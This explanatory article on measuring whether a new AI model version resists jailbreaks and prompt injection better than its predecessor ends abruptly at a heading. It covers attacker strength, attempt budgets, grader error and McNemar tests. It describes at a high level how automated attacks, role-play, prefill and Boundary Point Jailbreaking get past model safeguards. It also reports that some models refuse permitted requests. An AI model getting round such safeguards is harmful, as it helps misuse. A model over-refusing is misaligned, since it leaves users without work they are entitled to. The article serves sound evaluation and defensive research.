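Attackers improve between releases, and a better attacker can make a new model look weaker than its predecessor. OpenAI has trained progressively stronger attackers over several releases, most recently GPT-Red. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems. A tester who adopted it that month would probably have recorded a jump in successful attacks even if the models had not changed.

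More effort has the same effect as more skill. OpenAI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 more intensively than those of any earlier release, and spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for jailbreaks. That is a good reason to trust the testing of GPT-5.6, but it would be unfair to compare the number of jailbreaks found with the number found after a shorter search of a predecessor.

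The remedy is to run both the old and the new attacker on both versions. Suppose a tester attacked the old version in January, and 10% of attacks succeeded. In July the tester attacks the new version with an improved attacker, and 12% succeed. That looks like a regression. The tester then fills in the two missing results:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| January's attacker | 10% | 4% |
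| July's attacker | 30% | 12% |

Each row compares the two versions under one attacker, and the new version is much harder to break in both rows. The columns show that July's attacker is three times as successful as January's on either version. Security appeared to regress because January's attacker on the old version was compared with July's attacker on the new one.

The rows will not always show the same change between versions. If July's attacker had succeeded 12% of the time on both versions, the new version would block January's attacks better but be no harder for a current attacker to break. Someone deciding whether to upgrade should then give more weight to July's row, since real attackers can use July's methods too. It also helps to check which models each attacker practised on, because an attacker tuned on the new version will tend to make the old one look more secure.

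Wallace and colleagues ran a larger grid of this kind, with attackers and defenders saved at successive points in training. Later attackers were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every defender. Their training runs also show that it is misleading to judge progress by testing an attacker and a defender against each other while both are changing. The attacker's success rate against its current opponent rose and fell as each side adapted, while the defender's resistance on separate tests improved fairly steadily.

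To fill in the table, the tester has to keep a working copy of the old attacker, including a snapshot of any language model inside it, and have access to the old version of the target. Once the developer withdraws that version, nobody can run July's attacker on it, so the tester can complete only January's row, which shows how the new version handles an out-of-date attacker.

### How many attempts to allow

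The gap between two versions can also depend on the attempt budget. Gray Swan's newer indirect prompt injection benchmark illustrates this because Anthropic reports results on it for several budgets. Gray Swan built it with AISI, AISI's US counterpart and several developers. Competitors attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools, where a successful attack might leak private data or destroy files. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models.

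Choosing attacks that transfer makes the benchmark fairer to models that took part in the competition, because it leaves out attacks that exploit one model's quirks. It also leaves out weak attacks, so the scores are not typical of those that everyday attacks would produce. The table shows Anthropic's results for three models, with a calculated figure in the last column.

| Model | Measured ASR, 1 attempt | Measured ASR, 15 attempts | ASR at 15 attempts predicted from 1 attempt |
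|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The last column applies the earlier formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 4.8, this gives 1 − 0.995^15, or 7.2%. All three measured rates are lower than predicted, and rounding in the one-attempt figures is too small to explain the differences.

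The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a model may be easy to break in a few scenarios and nearly impossible to break in the rest. Extra attempts then add little, because they mostly go to scenarios that the attacker has already broken or is unlikely to break. Whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios, the true rate at *k* attempts is lower than the formula predicts from the average.

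Anthropic's tests with Shade show that successful attacks can be concentrated in a minority of scenarios. In the computer-use test, Shade had 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 tries succeeded against Opus 5 with its reasoning on, all in the same scenario. In the coding test, 0.56% of tries succeeded against Opus 5. With 200 tries per scenario, Shade broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, but it would have broken about 27 if that success rate had applied equally to all of them.

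The size of an improvement therefore depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of single tries that succeeded in the coding test fell from 7.03% to 0.56%, about a thirteenth of its earlier level. The number of scenarios that Shade broke at least once in 200 tries fell by less than half, from 23 to 13.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the ratio between the two Opus versions' attack success rates hardly changes, from 2.5 with one attempt to 2.75 with 15, but the gap grows from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate is ten times that of Opus 5 with 15 attempts and, allowing for rounding, 12 to 21 times with one.

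Allowing more attempts per scenario can reverse the ranking. Suppose attacks on the old version succeed 1% of the time in each of 100 scenarios, while attacks on the new version succeed half the time in three scenarios and never in the other 97. With one attempt per scenario, the ASR rises from 1% to 1.5%, which is a regression. With 15 attempts, it falls from 14% to 3%. The new version's weaknesses are serious but limited to three scenarios, and the developer can look for them and fix them.

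Predictions become less reliable as the number of attempts grows. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100, so a tester has to make all 100 attempts to find the ASR at that number.

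Tries also differ in their chance of success. Wallace and colleagues tested the same attacker in two ways, with the same number of queries each time. It did better when it could learn from each reply than when it made separate attempts and kept any that worked, and the gap grew with the number of queries. An attacker that learns may have a better chance on its fifteenth try than on its first, which raises the ASR, whereas concentration lowers it. Besides stating a budget of 15 tries, the tester should therefore say whether the attacker saw the replies, and publish results for at least a small and a large budget.

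### Timing human experts

AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests. It records how long its experts took as well as whether they succeeded, because success alone would give every version the same score.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about ten minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. The final attacks were about equally successful, so an ASR measured with them would have shown almost none of the improvement.

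AISI does not name the two systems or say that the same company made them, so this is evidence about leading systems in general and not necessarily about a model and its successor. The experts needed only ten minutes for the earlier system using a publicly known attack, but had to invent a new attack for the later one. Expert time therefore depends partly on what other people have already published. If someone publishes a working jailbreak for the later system, the next expert may need only ten minutes, even though the system has not changed.

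The result holds only for the kind of request tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives the example of a single model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have put much of their effort into biology. The Decoder reports that AISI needed about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. The difference between those six hours and the seven for biology does not show that security declined, because the requests were different and AISI's methods had advanced.

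Davies calls expert time a rough measure, and says that he and his colleagues keep developing more sophisticated attacks as defences improve. Improving automated attackers pose the same problem, but it is harder to fix with experts because they can't go back to what they knew six months ago. The best substitute is to test both versions in the same period with several experts of similar skill, half starting with the old version and half with the new one. A 40-fold difference is too large to attribute to one expert's luck, though luck could easily explain a difference between five hours and seven.

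Competitions bring in more human attackers. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which experts attacked several models without knowing which was which. There were 11 new scenarios, and each expert could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model. The ASR was 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.19% for Sonnet 5. This is better evidence of improvement than the benchmark could give for these two models, because the same group attacked both in the same week and could not favour either by name. The ASR fell more in coding, from 3.3% to 0.1%, than in other tool use, where it fell from 0.83% to 0.35%.

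People in a contest choose how to spend their time, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled competitors had a disproportionate influence on the results. The ASR is a share of all attempts, so many failed attempts by beginners can lower it even if the model is no more secure.

### Which design answers which question

A developer who wants to know whether an old weakness has returned should replay a fixed set of attacks on both versions. This test also takes the fewest resources to run on every snapshot during training. To learn whether the new version is harder for a current attacker to break, the tester needs to run the same adaptive attacker with the same budget on both versions. Expert time is most useful for the best defended systems, where an automated attacker may find nothing and the tester still needs to learn how much skilled work a break would take. FAR.AI's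 dollar estimates provide a similar measure for automated attacks.

Results from one test design can't replace results from another, as the tests of GPT-5.6 show. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, none succeeded. GPT-Red's success rate with new attacks in the same scenarios fell with each release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. But on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.5. A series of 15 attempts broke the newer model 20.0% of the time and the older one 20.8% of the time.

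The type of attack probably explains part of this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 were better for instructions typed directly into a chat than for those that arrived through tools. But the older competition and the newer benchmark both used indirect attacks, so the type of attack can't explain why their results differ. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5 and then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 would then be especially good at resisting GPT-Red, and a test with GPT-Red would overstate how much harder the model had become for anyone else to break. A customer choosing between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 should give more weight to attacks from people who had no part in training either model.

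## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

After the attacks have run, a grader decides which replies count as successes. The grader can be a person but is usually another language model. The rule for success and the grader's mistakes can each make two versions look different when they aren't, or hide a real difference.

### Rules for success

Under the loosest rule, an attack succeeds if the model does not refuse. A stricter rule requires the reply to contain harmful content. The strictest also requires that content to be specific and correct enough for the attacker to act on.

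Suppose a tester sends the same 100 attacks to two versions. The old version refuses 78, answers 4 safely and gives 18 harmful replies, 6 of them useful. The new version refuses 55, answers 33 safely and gives 12 harmful replies, 9 of them useful.

| Rule for success | Old version | New version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not refuse | 22% | 45% | +23 |
| The reply was harmful | 18% | 12% | −6 |
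| The reply was harmful and useful | 6% | 9% | +3 |

The new version looks much worse, better or slightly worse, depending on the rule. Real updates could easily produce this pattern. Safe-completion training replaces some refusals with safe partial answers, and a more capable model gives better help when it does comply with a harmful request. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* says that OpenAI compared GPT-5, its first model with safe-completion training, with o3, which it had trained to refuse. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would penalise GPT-5 for safe answers to questions that o3 refused.

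*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) measured the effect of the rule on real replies. Bin Safi sent 900 jailbreak prompts to each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and had a grader sort the replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Qwen failed to refuse 52.0% of the prompts and Gemma 28.4%, a gap of almost 24 points. But Qwen complied with 16.9% and Gemma with 14.2%, a gap of less than three points.

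Refusals can also be hard to define. A model asked how to steal card data may instead explain how to protect it. When Bin Safi decided to treat such replies as evasions, one grader's non-refusal rate rose by 8.9 points. Bin Safi made this decision and two others after the first round of grading. Together, the three raised that grader's non-refusal rate by 16.3 points, while the compliance rate stayed at about 22%.

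The non-refusal rule also counts "empty" jailbreaks, where the model doesn't refuse but its reply has little real content. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, cites an earlier finding that many jailbreaks with high attack success rates produced such replies. For most comparisons, counting only replies with harmful content is therefore the better main rule. The tester can publish the non-refusal rate alongside the main result, as Bin Safi recommends.

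The tester should write down the chosen rule, with examples, before reading any replies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely do this, and without a written rule nobody can tell how accurate the grader is. Prompt injection is often easier to score because the tester can define success as an action, such as sending a file to the attacker.

### How grader errors change a score

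A grader can miss real successes and can also count failures as successes. Let *p* be the true attack success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the grader catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose attacks really succeed 3% of the time against both versions, and the grader catches 90% of the successes. With the old version it wrongly counts 2% of the failures, and with the new version 4%, perhaps because the new version declines in a friendlier tone. The measured rates are

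old: 0.9 × 3% + 0.02 × 97% = 4.6%

new: 0.9 × 3% + 0.04 × 97% = 6.6%

The tester would report a regression of two points that never happened.

False alarms matter most when the model is secure, because nearly all attacks fail and the grader could miscount any of those failures as a success. In this example, false alarms make up 42% of the successes counted against the old version and 59% of those counted against the new one. They can also hide an improvement. If the true rate fell from 1% to 0.1% while *s* stayed at 90% and *f* at 2%, the measured rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.1%.

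Grading errors matter more when the tester allows more attempts. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successes and its errors are independent, a model that no attack succeeds against has a 26% chance of appearing to break within 15 attempts. At a 4% error rate, the chance is 46%. Real errors tend to recur on similar replies, so the effect is usually smaller, but a tester who allows many attempts should have a person confirm each success.

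Checking the grader's overall accuracy is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the grader judges about 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured success rate is still 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the grader makes different errors on each. It catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

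### Correcting for grader error

If the tester knows *s* and *f*, they can work backwards from the measured rate, *m*:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This gives (4.64% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 3% for the old version above and (6.58% − 4%) / (90% − 4%) = 3% for the new one, so the false regression disappears. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model graders.

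To estimate *s* and *f*, people label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the grader's verdicts. At a true rate of 3%, a random sample of 300 replies contains only about nine real successes, so the estimate of *s* will be rough. The other 291 or so replies give a better estimate of *f*, and *f* matters more when the true rate is this low. The corrected rate can fall below zero if *m* is smaller than the estimate of *f*. The tester can then say only that the true rate is probably close to zero.

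A poor grader makes the correction unstable because the formula divides by *s* − *f*. One small model that Gao tested as a grader caught only 6% of harmful replies, so its *s* − *f* was at most 0.06. Dividing by a number that small magnifies any error in the measured rate at least 16-fold, so the tester needs a better grader.

Gao suggests a simpler correction for graders that raise too many false alarms, multiplying the measured rate by the grader's precision (the share of its counted successes that are real). But precision depends on how often attacks succeed. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 2%, precision is 58% when the true rate is 3% and 92% when it is 20%. A tester who measured precision on the old version therefore can't reuse that figure for a new version whose security may have changed.

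### When the new version writes differently

The Rogan–Gladen correction has a similar problem. It works for both versions only if the tester uses the right *s* and *f* for each, and a change in writing style can alter either. Suppose the tester measured *f* on the old version, found 2%, and used that figure for the new version too. The new version's corrected rate would be (6.58% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 5.2%, compared with 3% for the old one. The correction would widen the false regression from 1.9 points to 2.2.

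*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger error of this kind in a test of ordinary biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The grader was far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma wrote them. With a grader this weak, even a method that starts from human labels for each model and uses the grader only to refine the estimate overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at 14.9 points.

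In a jailbreak test, a new version might refuse in its first line and then comply. Gao simulated this by adding one sentence of refusal to the start of harmful replies that the graders had correctly identified. The three language models that Gao used as graders changed 39% to 88% of their verdicts to "not harmful". A classifier trained to detect harmful replies changed only 0.4%. Two people read 80 of the replies whose verdicts had changed after this or similar additions, and all 80 were still harmful.

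Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time against both versions, and the grader normally catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes. If the new version starts every harmful reply with an apology, and *s* falls by the lowest of these figures, 39%, it drops from 90% to about 55%, and the measured rate drops from 19.6% to 12.6%. The tester would report a seven-point improvement, although the only change was the added apology.

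Gao's language-model graders were small, and two of the three flip rates rest on fewer than 50 replies, so a leading model may do better. But the weakness also appears outside Gao's set-up. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which an apologetic opening alone shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. Style can also cause false alarms. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, two graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's typical safe replies for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

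### Grader errors in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI ran into grader errors when it compared GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.1 Instant in December 2025. On a set of known jailbreaks, the share of safe replies fell from 97.6% to 87.8%, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The attack success rate therefore rose about fivefold, from 2.4% to 12.2%. OpenAI found that some of the errors were "due to grader issues". The rest appeared to be a real regression in how the model handled some requests for help with illicit activities.

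OpenAI did not publish how many errors fell into each group. But if half of GPT-5.2 Instant's apparent failures were grader errors and none of GPT-5.1 Instant's were, the attack success rate would still have risen from 2.4% to 6.1%. OpenAI's test of difficult conversations based on real use also suggests that safety declined. In the illicit category, safe replies fell from 85.3% to 82.7%, although the drop is small and that test does not use jailbreaks.

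Reviewing only the attacks scored as successful can bias a comparison. Reviewers may find attacks that were wrongly scored as successful, but they won't find successful attacks that were scored as failed, so their corrections can only improve the model's score. If they do this only for the new version, they favour it over its predecessor.

A manual check can also confirm a regression. In April 2026 OpenAI added tests of how well a monitor can detect problems from a model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of tasks. After reading samples, OpenAI concluded that a substantial part of one decline may have come from a mismatch in how the test labelled answers, but the missed cases behind the other appeared genuine. These tests don't measure resistance to attack, but an apparent security regression can also be checked by reading samples.

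Grader errors also affected a joint exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes attacking the models with 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the errors, OpenAI concluded that the grader caused most of this gap. The much weaker results of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remained valid despite some grader errors.

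The grader usually went wrong when a model declined or redirected a request subtly. In one attack, a landlord who despised families with babies, old people and disabled people asked how to sound professional and stay within the law. The prompt also banned apologies and words such as "cannot". Sonnet 4 said it would not advise on discrimination and then listed lawful ways to choose tenants, which the grader counted as a successful defence. Opus 4 gave much the same advice without first refusing, and the grader counted that as a failure.

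Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. A new version that redirects more often than its predecessor could also be misgraded more often. The scoring method probably made this worse, because it covered only the tenth of attempts that the grader rated most harmful, which includes safe replies it mistook for very harmful ones.

### Regrading both versions

To compare two versions fairly, the tester should grade the stored replies of both with the same model snapshot, instructions, settings and written rule. If the tester reuses the predecessor's published score instead, a difference in scores may come from the graders. Bin Safi gave the same 900 Gemma replies to eight graders, and the compliance rate ranged from 0% to 19.9%. The grader that found no compliance still agreed with the main grader on 78% of the replies, because most were clear refusals. Publishing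 how many replies the grader put in each category would have exposed the problem.

Sometimes the tester has to change graders, for example because a developer withdraws the model that did the grading. The new grader should then score both versions' stored replies. This works even if the old version is no longer available.

People should then read the replies to every prompt on which the two versions got different verdicts. Suppose the tester sends 500 attacks, and the grader counts 30 successes against the old version and 40 against the new one, with 5 prompts succeeding against both. The verdicts differ on 60 prompts, of which 25 succeeded only against the old version and 35 only against the new one, so people need to read 120 replies instead of 1,000. If they find that 5 of the 25 and 20 of the 35 were safe redirections, the totals become 25 and 20, and the success rate falls from 5% to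 4% instead of rising from 6% to 8%.

The readers should not know which version wrote which reply. They also need a random sample of the prompts on which the verdict stayed the same. If the old version refused and the new one apologised and then complied, a grader that counts any apology as a refusal would mark both attacks as failures, and the prompt would not appear among the 60.

Human readers make mistakes too. In Bin Safi's study, two people labelling the same replies agreed on 85% of Qwen's and 79% of Gemma's. In Gao's check, the added refusal sentence misled a careful reader twice. Having two people read each reply, and a third settle disagreements, catches many of these errors.

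Gao's experiment also provides an easy way to test the grader. The tester adds a refusal sentence to replies that people have already labelled harmful and counts how many of the grader's verdicts change. If many do, the grader is unsuitable for comparing versions that begin their replies differently. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each target model, which here means estimating *s* and *f* from human labels on each version's replies.

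### Refusing more and being harder to break

A model can refuse more requests because it answers a narrower range of them, without becoming more robust. Robustness is how well its refusals hold when someone tries to get around them.

A version that refuses more plain harmful requests can still be far easier to break. Suppose one version refuses 90 of 100 such requests, but a simple role-play prompt overcomes 80% of those refusals. An attacker gets 10 answers by asking directly and 72 more by role-play, or 82 in total. Another version refuses only 80 of the requests, but the role-play overcomes just 10% of its refusals, so the attacker gets 20 answers directly and 8 by role-play, or 28 in total.

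A comparison should also report how often each model refuses legitimate requests, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 show. Anthropic gave both models 61 malicious requests about hacking and 61 sensitive but permitted ones in Claude Code, and ran each request ten times. It also sent both models harmful and harmless requests through the API and on claude.ai. Most of these were plain requests, so the results mainly measure whether the models help or refuse.

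| Where the models ran | Harmful requests that got help, Sonnet 4.6 → 5 | Permitted requests that did not get help, Sonnet 4.6 → 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 23.40% → 7.63% | 2.67% → 8.45% |
| API | 2.29% → 3.35% | 0.40% → 0.59% |
| claude.ai | 1.71% → 0.80% | 0.99% → 1.54% |

In Claude Code, Sonnet 5 helped with malicious requests about a third as often as Sonnet 4.6, but it failed to help with permitted requests about three times as often. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were malicious, Sonnet 5 would help with about 1.6 fewer malicious requests per 1,000 and fail to help with about 57 more permitted ones. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the malicious requests are dangerous enough, but readers can't judge it from the refusal rate for malicious requests alone.

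A model can refuse more malicious requests without refusing more legitimate ones. In the same Claude Code test, Claude Opus 4.8 refused more malicious requests than Sonnet 5 and also helped with more permitted ones. In the API results, Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on both kinds of request, so greater caution doesn't explain the difference there either. Anthropic attributed the declines to Sonnet 5 sometimes adding specific doses to safety advice about illegal drugs and being too cautious about questions on explosives, such as those about safety procedures.

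Sonnet 5's results under attack were also mixed. It resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor and refused more malicious coding requests, but Anthropic reports minor regressions in its resistance to harmful system prompts and to "prefill", in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

The tester should report the attack success rate together with the over-refusal rate, which is how often each version refuses harmless requests on the same subjects as the attacks. If both versions refuse these requests equally often, a fall in the attack success rate is less likely to be due to extra caution.

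### When a success does more harm

How much an attacker gains from each success depends on the model's ability and how much of that ability remains after the jailbreak. A jailbreak can make the model's answers worse, for instance by forcing it to work in a cipher. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax".

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that jailbreaks reduce performance less in more capable models. They tested Claude models on multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, using 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Even under a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at that setting scored higher on every benchmark than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one. The loss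 was smaller largely because the more capable models could read ciphers that the weaker ones could not.

The most effective attack was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches for text to put before a question so that a filter lets the question through. It got past Anthropic's filters on 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts and lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%.

Evaluators can combine these losses with an attack success rate. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed against both an older and a newer model, so 1,000 attacks on each model produce 50 successes. Without a jailbreak, the older model would answer 60% of the attackers' questions correctly and the newer one 90%. If the jailbroken older model loses 33.1% of its score and the newer one 7.7%, the attackers get about 20 correct answers from the older model and 42 from the newer one. The newer model's attack success rate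 would have to fall by about half for attackers to get no more correct answers from it than from the older model.

Multiple-choice questions are a stand-in for real misuse, which may take weeks of laboratory work or a long series of actions on a computer. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced performance more on harder reasoning tasks. In a preliminary test, an agent based on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% of its performance. The losses varied widely between jailbreaks, so a tester should measure the loss for the attacks that broke each version.

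Zhu and colleagues' method makes this fairly easy. The tester applies the successful jailbreaks to harmless technical questions with known answers and checks how many each version still gets right. Nobody has to judge whether a dangerous recipe would work. The tester can publish the result beside the attack success rate.

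## Testing whether the difference is real

After grading, the tester has two counts of successful attacks, and they will rarely be equal. Even two copies of one model can get different scores, because a model's replies vary from run to run. A test also covers only a sample of the attacks that people might try. The tester therefore has to work out whether luck alone could easily have produced the difference.

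### The same totals, two different answers

Suppose the tester sends the same 400 attack prompts to both versions. If 20 succeed against the predecessor and 32 against the new version, the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 5% to 8%. A standard test for comparing two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.085, meaning that if the two versions were equally secure, a difference at least this large would appear about 8.5% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, so by this test the rise could be due to chance.

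But the standard test treats the results as if they came from two separate sets of prompts. Because both versions faced the same 400, the tester can make a paired comparison, which means checking each prompt to see which versions it broke. The totals of 20 and 32 are compatible with very different patterns:

| | Versions share most weaknesses | Versions share few weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that broke both versions | 18 | 2 |
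| Prompts that broke only the new version | 14 | 30 |
| Prompts that broke only the old version | 2 | 18 |
| Prompts that broke neither | 366 | 350 |
| p-value from the paired test | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| Change in ASR, with margin of error | +3.0 ± 1.9 points | +3.0 ± 3.4 points |

The rise is very unlikely to be luck if the versions share most of their weaknesses, but it is only weak evidence of a real difference if they share few.

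### The McNemar test

The p-values in the table come from the McNemar test, which uses only the prompts that had different results on the two versions. When the versions share most weaknesses, 384 of the 400 prompts have the same result on both, so they give no evidence that either version is easier to break. Each of the other 16 broke exactly one version. If the versions were equally secure, each of these 16 prompts would be as likely to break one as the other, like a coin landing heads or tails.

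The new version "won" 14 of the 16 flips. There are 65,536 possible sequences of 16 flips, and 137 of them have at least 14 heads, so the chance is 137/65,536, or about 0.002. The tester would have been just as surprised by 14 flips the other way, so the chance doubles to 0.004. In general,

p-value = 2 × [C(*d*, 0) + C(*d*, 1) + … + C(*d*, *m*)] / 2^*d*

Here *d* is the number of prompts on which the versions differ, *m* is the smaller of the two counts, and C(*d*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *d*. If the two counts are equal, the p-value is 1.

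This "exact" form of the test is cautious, so it misses more real differences. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often it would raise a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. A test with a 5% threshold should do so up to 5% of the time, but the exact test averaged only 2%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed. In the example, this lowers the p-value from 0.004 to 0.002, and the difference is significant either way. In a study of 161 cancer patients that they reanalysed, it lowered the p-value from 0.053 to 0.035, which made the result significant at the 5% threshold. Mid-p is a sensible choice for testers who worry about missing regressions, as long as they choose it before seeing the results.

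Pairing helps most when the same prompts tend to break both versions. If their weaknesses were unrelated, the two versions would differ on about 49 of the 400 prompts, close to the 48 in the right-hand column of the table, and the paired test would have no advantage. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, calls an unpaired test on paired data "both invalid and less powerful". The test is always invalid on paired data because it assumes separate samples, but how much power it loses depends on how much the versions' weaknesses overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports one check in which accounting for the pairing made little difference.

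A paired comparison also needs a usable result from both systems on every prompt. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) used the McNemar test to rank seven models by how safely they handled the same prompts. For the comparison without content filters, it kept only prompts that every model had completed, which left 637 of 1,377. A tester who drops that many prompts should check whether the rest still resemble the original set.

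### The margin of error

A p-value doesn't show how large the change might be. For that the tester needs a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If *b* prompts broke only the new version and *c* broke only the old one, out of *n*, then

change in ASR = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

95% margin = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

With 14 and 2 out of 400, the change is 3.0 points and the margin is 1.9, so the data are consistent with a rise of about 1 to 5 points. With 30 and 18, the interval runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 6.4. This formula is approximate and becomes unreliable when the versions differ on only a few prompts.

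Developers sometimes publish a separate interval for each version instead. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave 95% intervals for its fixed sets of jailbreaks, which is more informative than giving only percentages. But readers can't tell whether two versions differ just from whether their intervals overlap. In the 400-prompt example, the intervals are about 3.3% to 7.6% for the old version and 5.7% to 11.1% for the new one. They overlap, even though the paired test can give a p-value of 0.004. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) makes this mistake in a test of gender stereotyping, where it reports no meaningful difference between models because their intervals overlap.

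### When the total hasn't changed

Suppose 15 prompts break only the new version and 15 break only the old one. Both versions have the same attack success rate, and the McNemar test gives a p-value of 1. But an attacker with one of the first 15 prompts now has a jailbreak that didn't work before, and it is no less useful because 15 other prompts stopped working.

The McNemar test detects only a net shift in one direction, so it can't detect a lost defence that is offset by improvements elsewhere. People checking for grading errors will already be reading the prompts that succeed only against the new version, and they should look for what those prompts have in common even if the two versions' scores are equal. If 12 of 15 such prompts ask for help with malware, or use the same role-play, the new version has probably lost a particular defence, and the developer knows where to look. If the prompts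 have nothing in common, many may be ones that work some of the time on either version.

### The GPT-5.5 Instant results

OpenAI used the exact McNemar test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant, which it released in May 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on difficult conversations based on real use. These conversations were not purpose-built jailbreaks, but the test works the same way for both. The table shows the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's content rules.

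| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points | Marked as significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 92.5% | 93.4% | +0.9 | No |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 92.7% | 95.7% | +3.0 | No |
| Extremism | 100.0% | 94.3% | −5.7 | No |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | −7.7 | No |
| Self-harm | 88.4% | 87.8% | −0.6 | No |
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% | −16.4 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | −5.1 | Yes |
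| Sexual content involving minors | 84.5% | 81.0% | −3.5 | No |

The score for hate fell further than the score for sexual content, yet only the fall for sexual content counts as significant, probably because the hate test used too few prompts. OpenAI doesn't give the number, but the two hate scores match 47 and 43 safe replies out of 52. If that is right, GPT-5.5 Instant gave only four more unsafe replies than its predecessor. With those totals, the p-value is lowest if four prompts got worse and none improved, and even then it is 0.125, so the difference could not have reached significance.

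The gore scores are consistent with 111 safe replies out of 128 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 90 for the newer model. GPT-5.3 Instant would then have failed on 17 prompts, so at most 17 could have improved. If all 17 did, 38 others must have got worse to produce the net fall of 21, and the p-value would still be below 0.01. The fall is therefore significant however the individual prompts changed.

Sexual content is the only category where pairing probably determined whether the difference was significant. Judging by the scores, the set had about 267 prompts. An unpaired test on a set of that size would give a p-value of about 0.12, so the fall would have had no asterisk. The paired test could detect it because the versions gave the same result on most prompts, and most of the changes were for the worse.

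### Failing to find a regression

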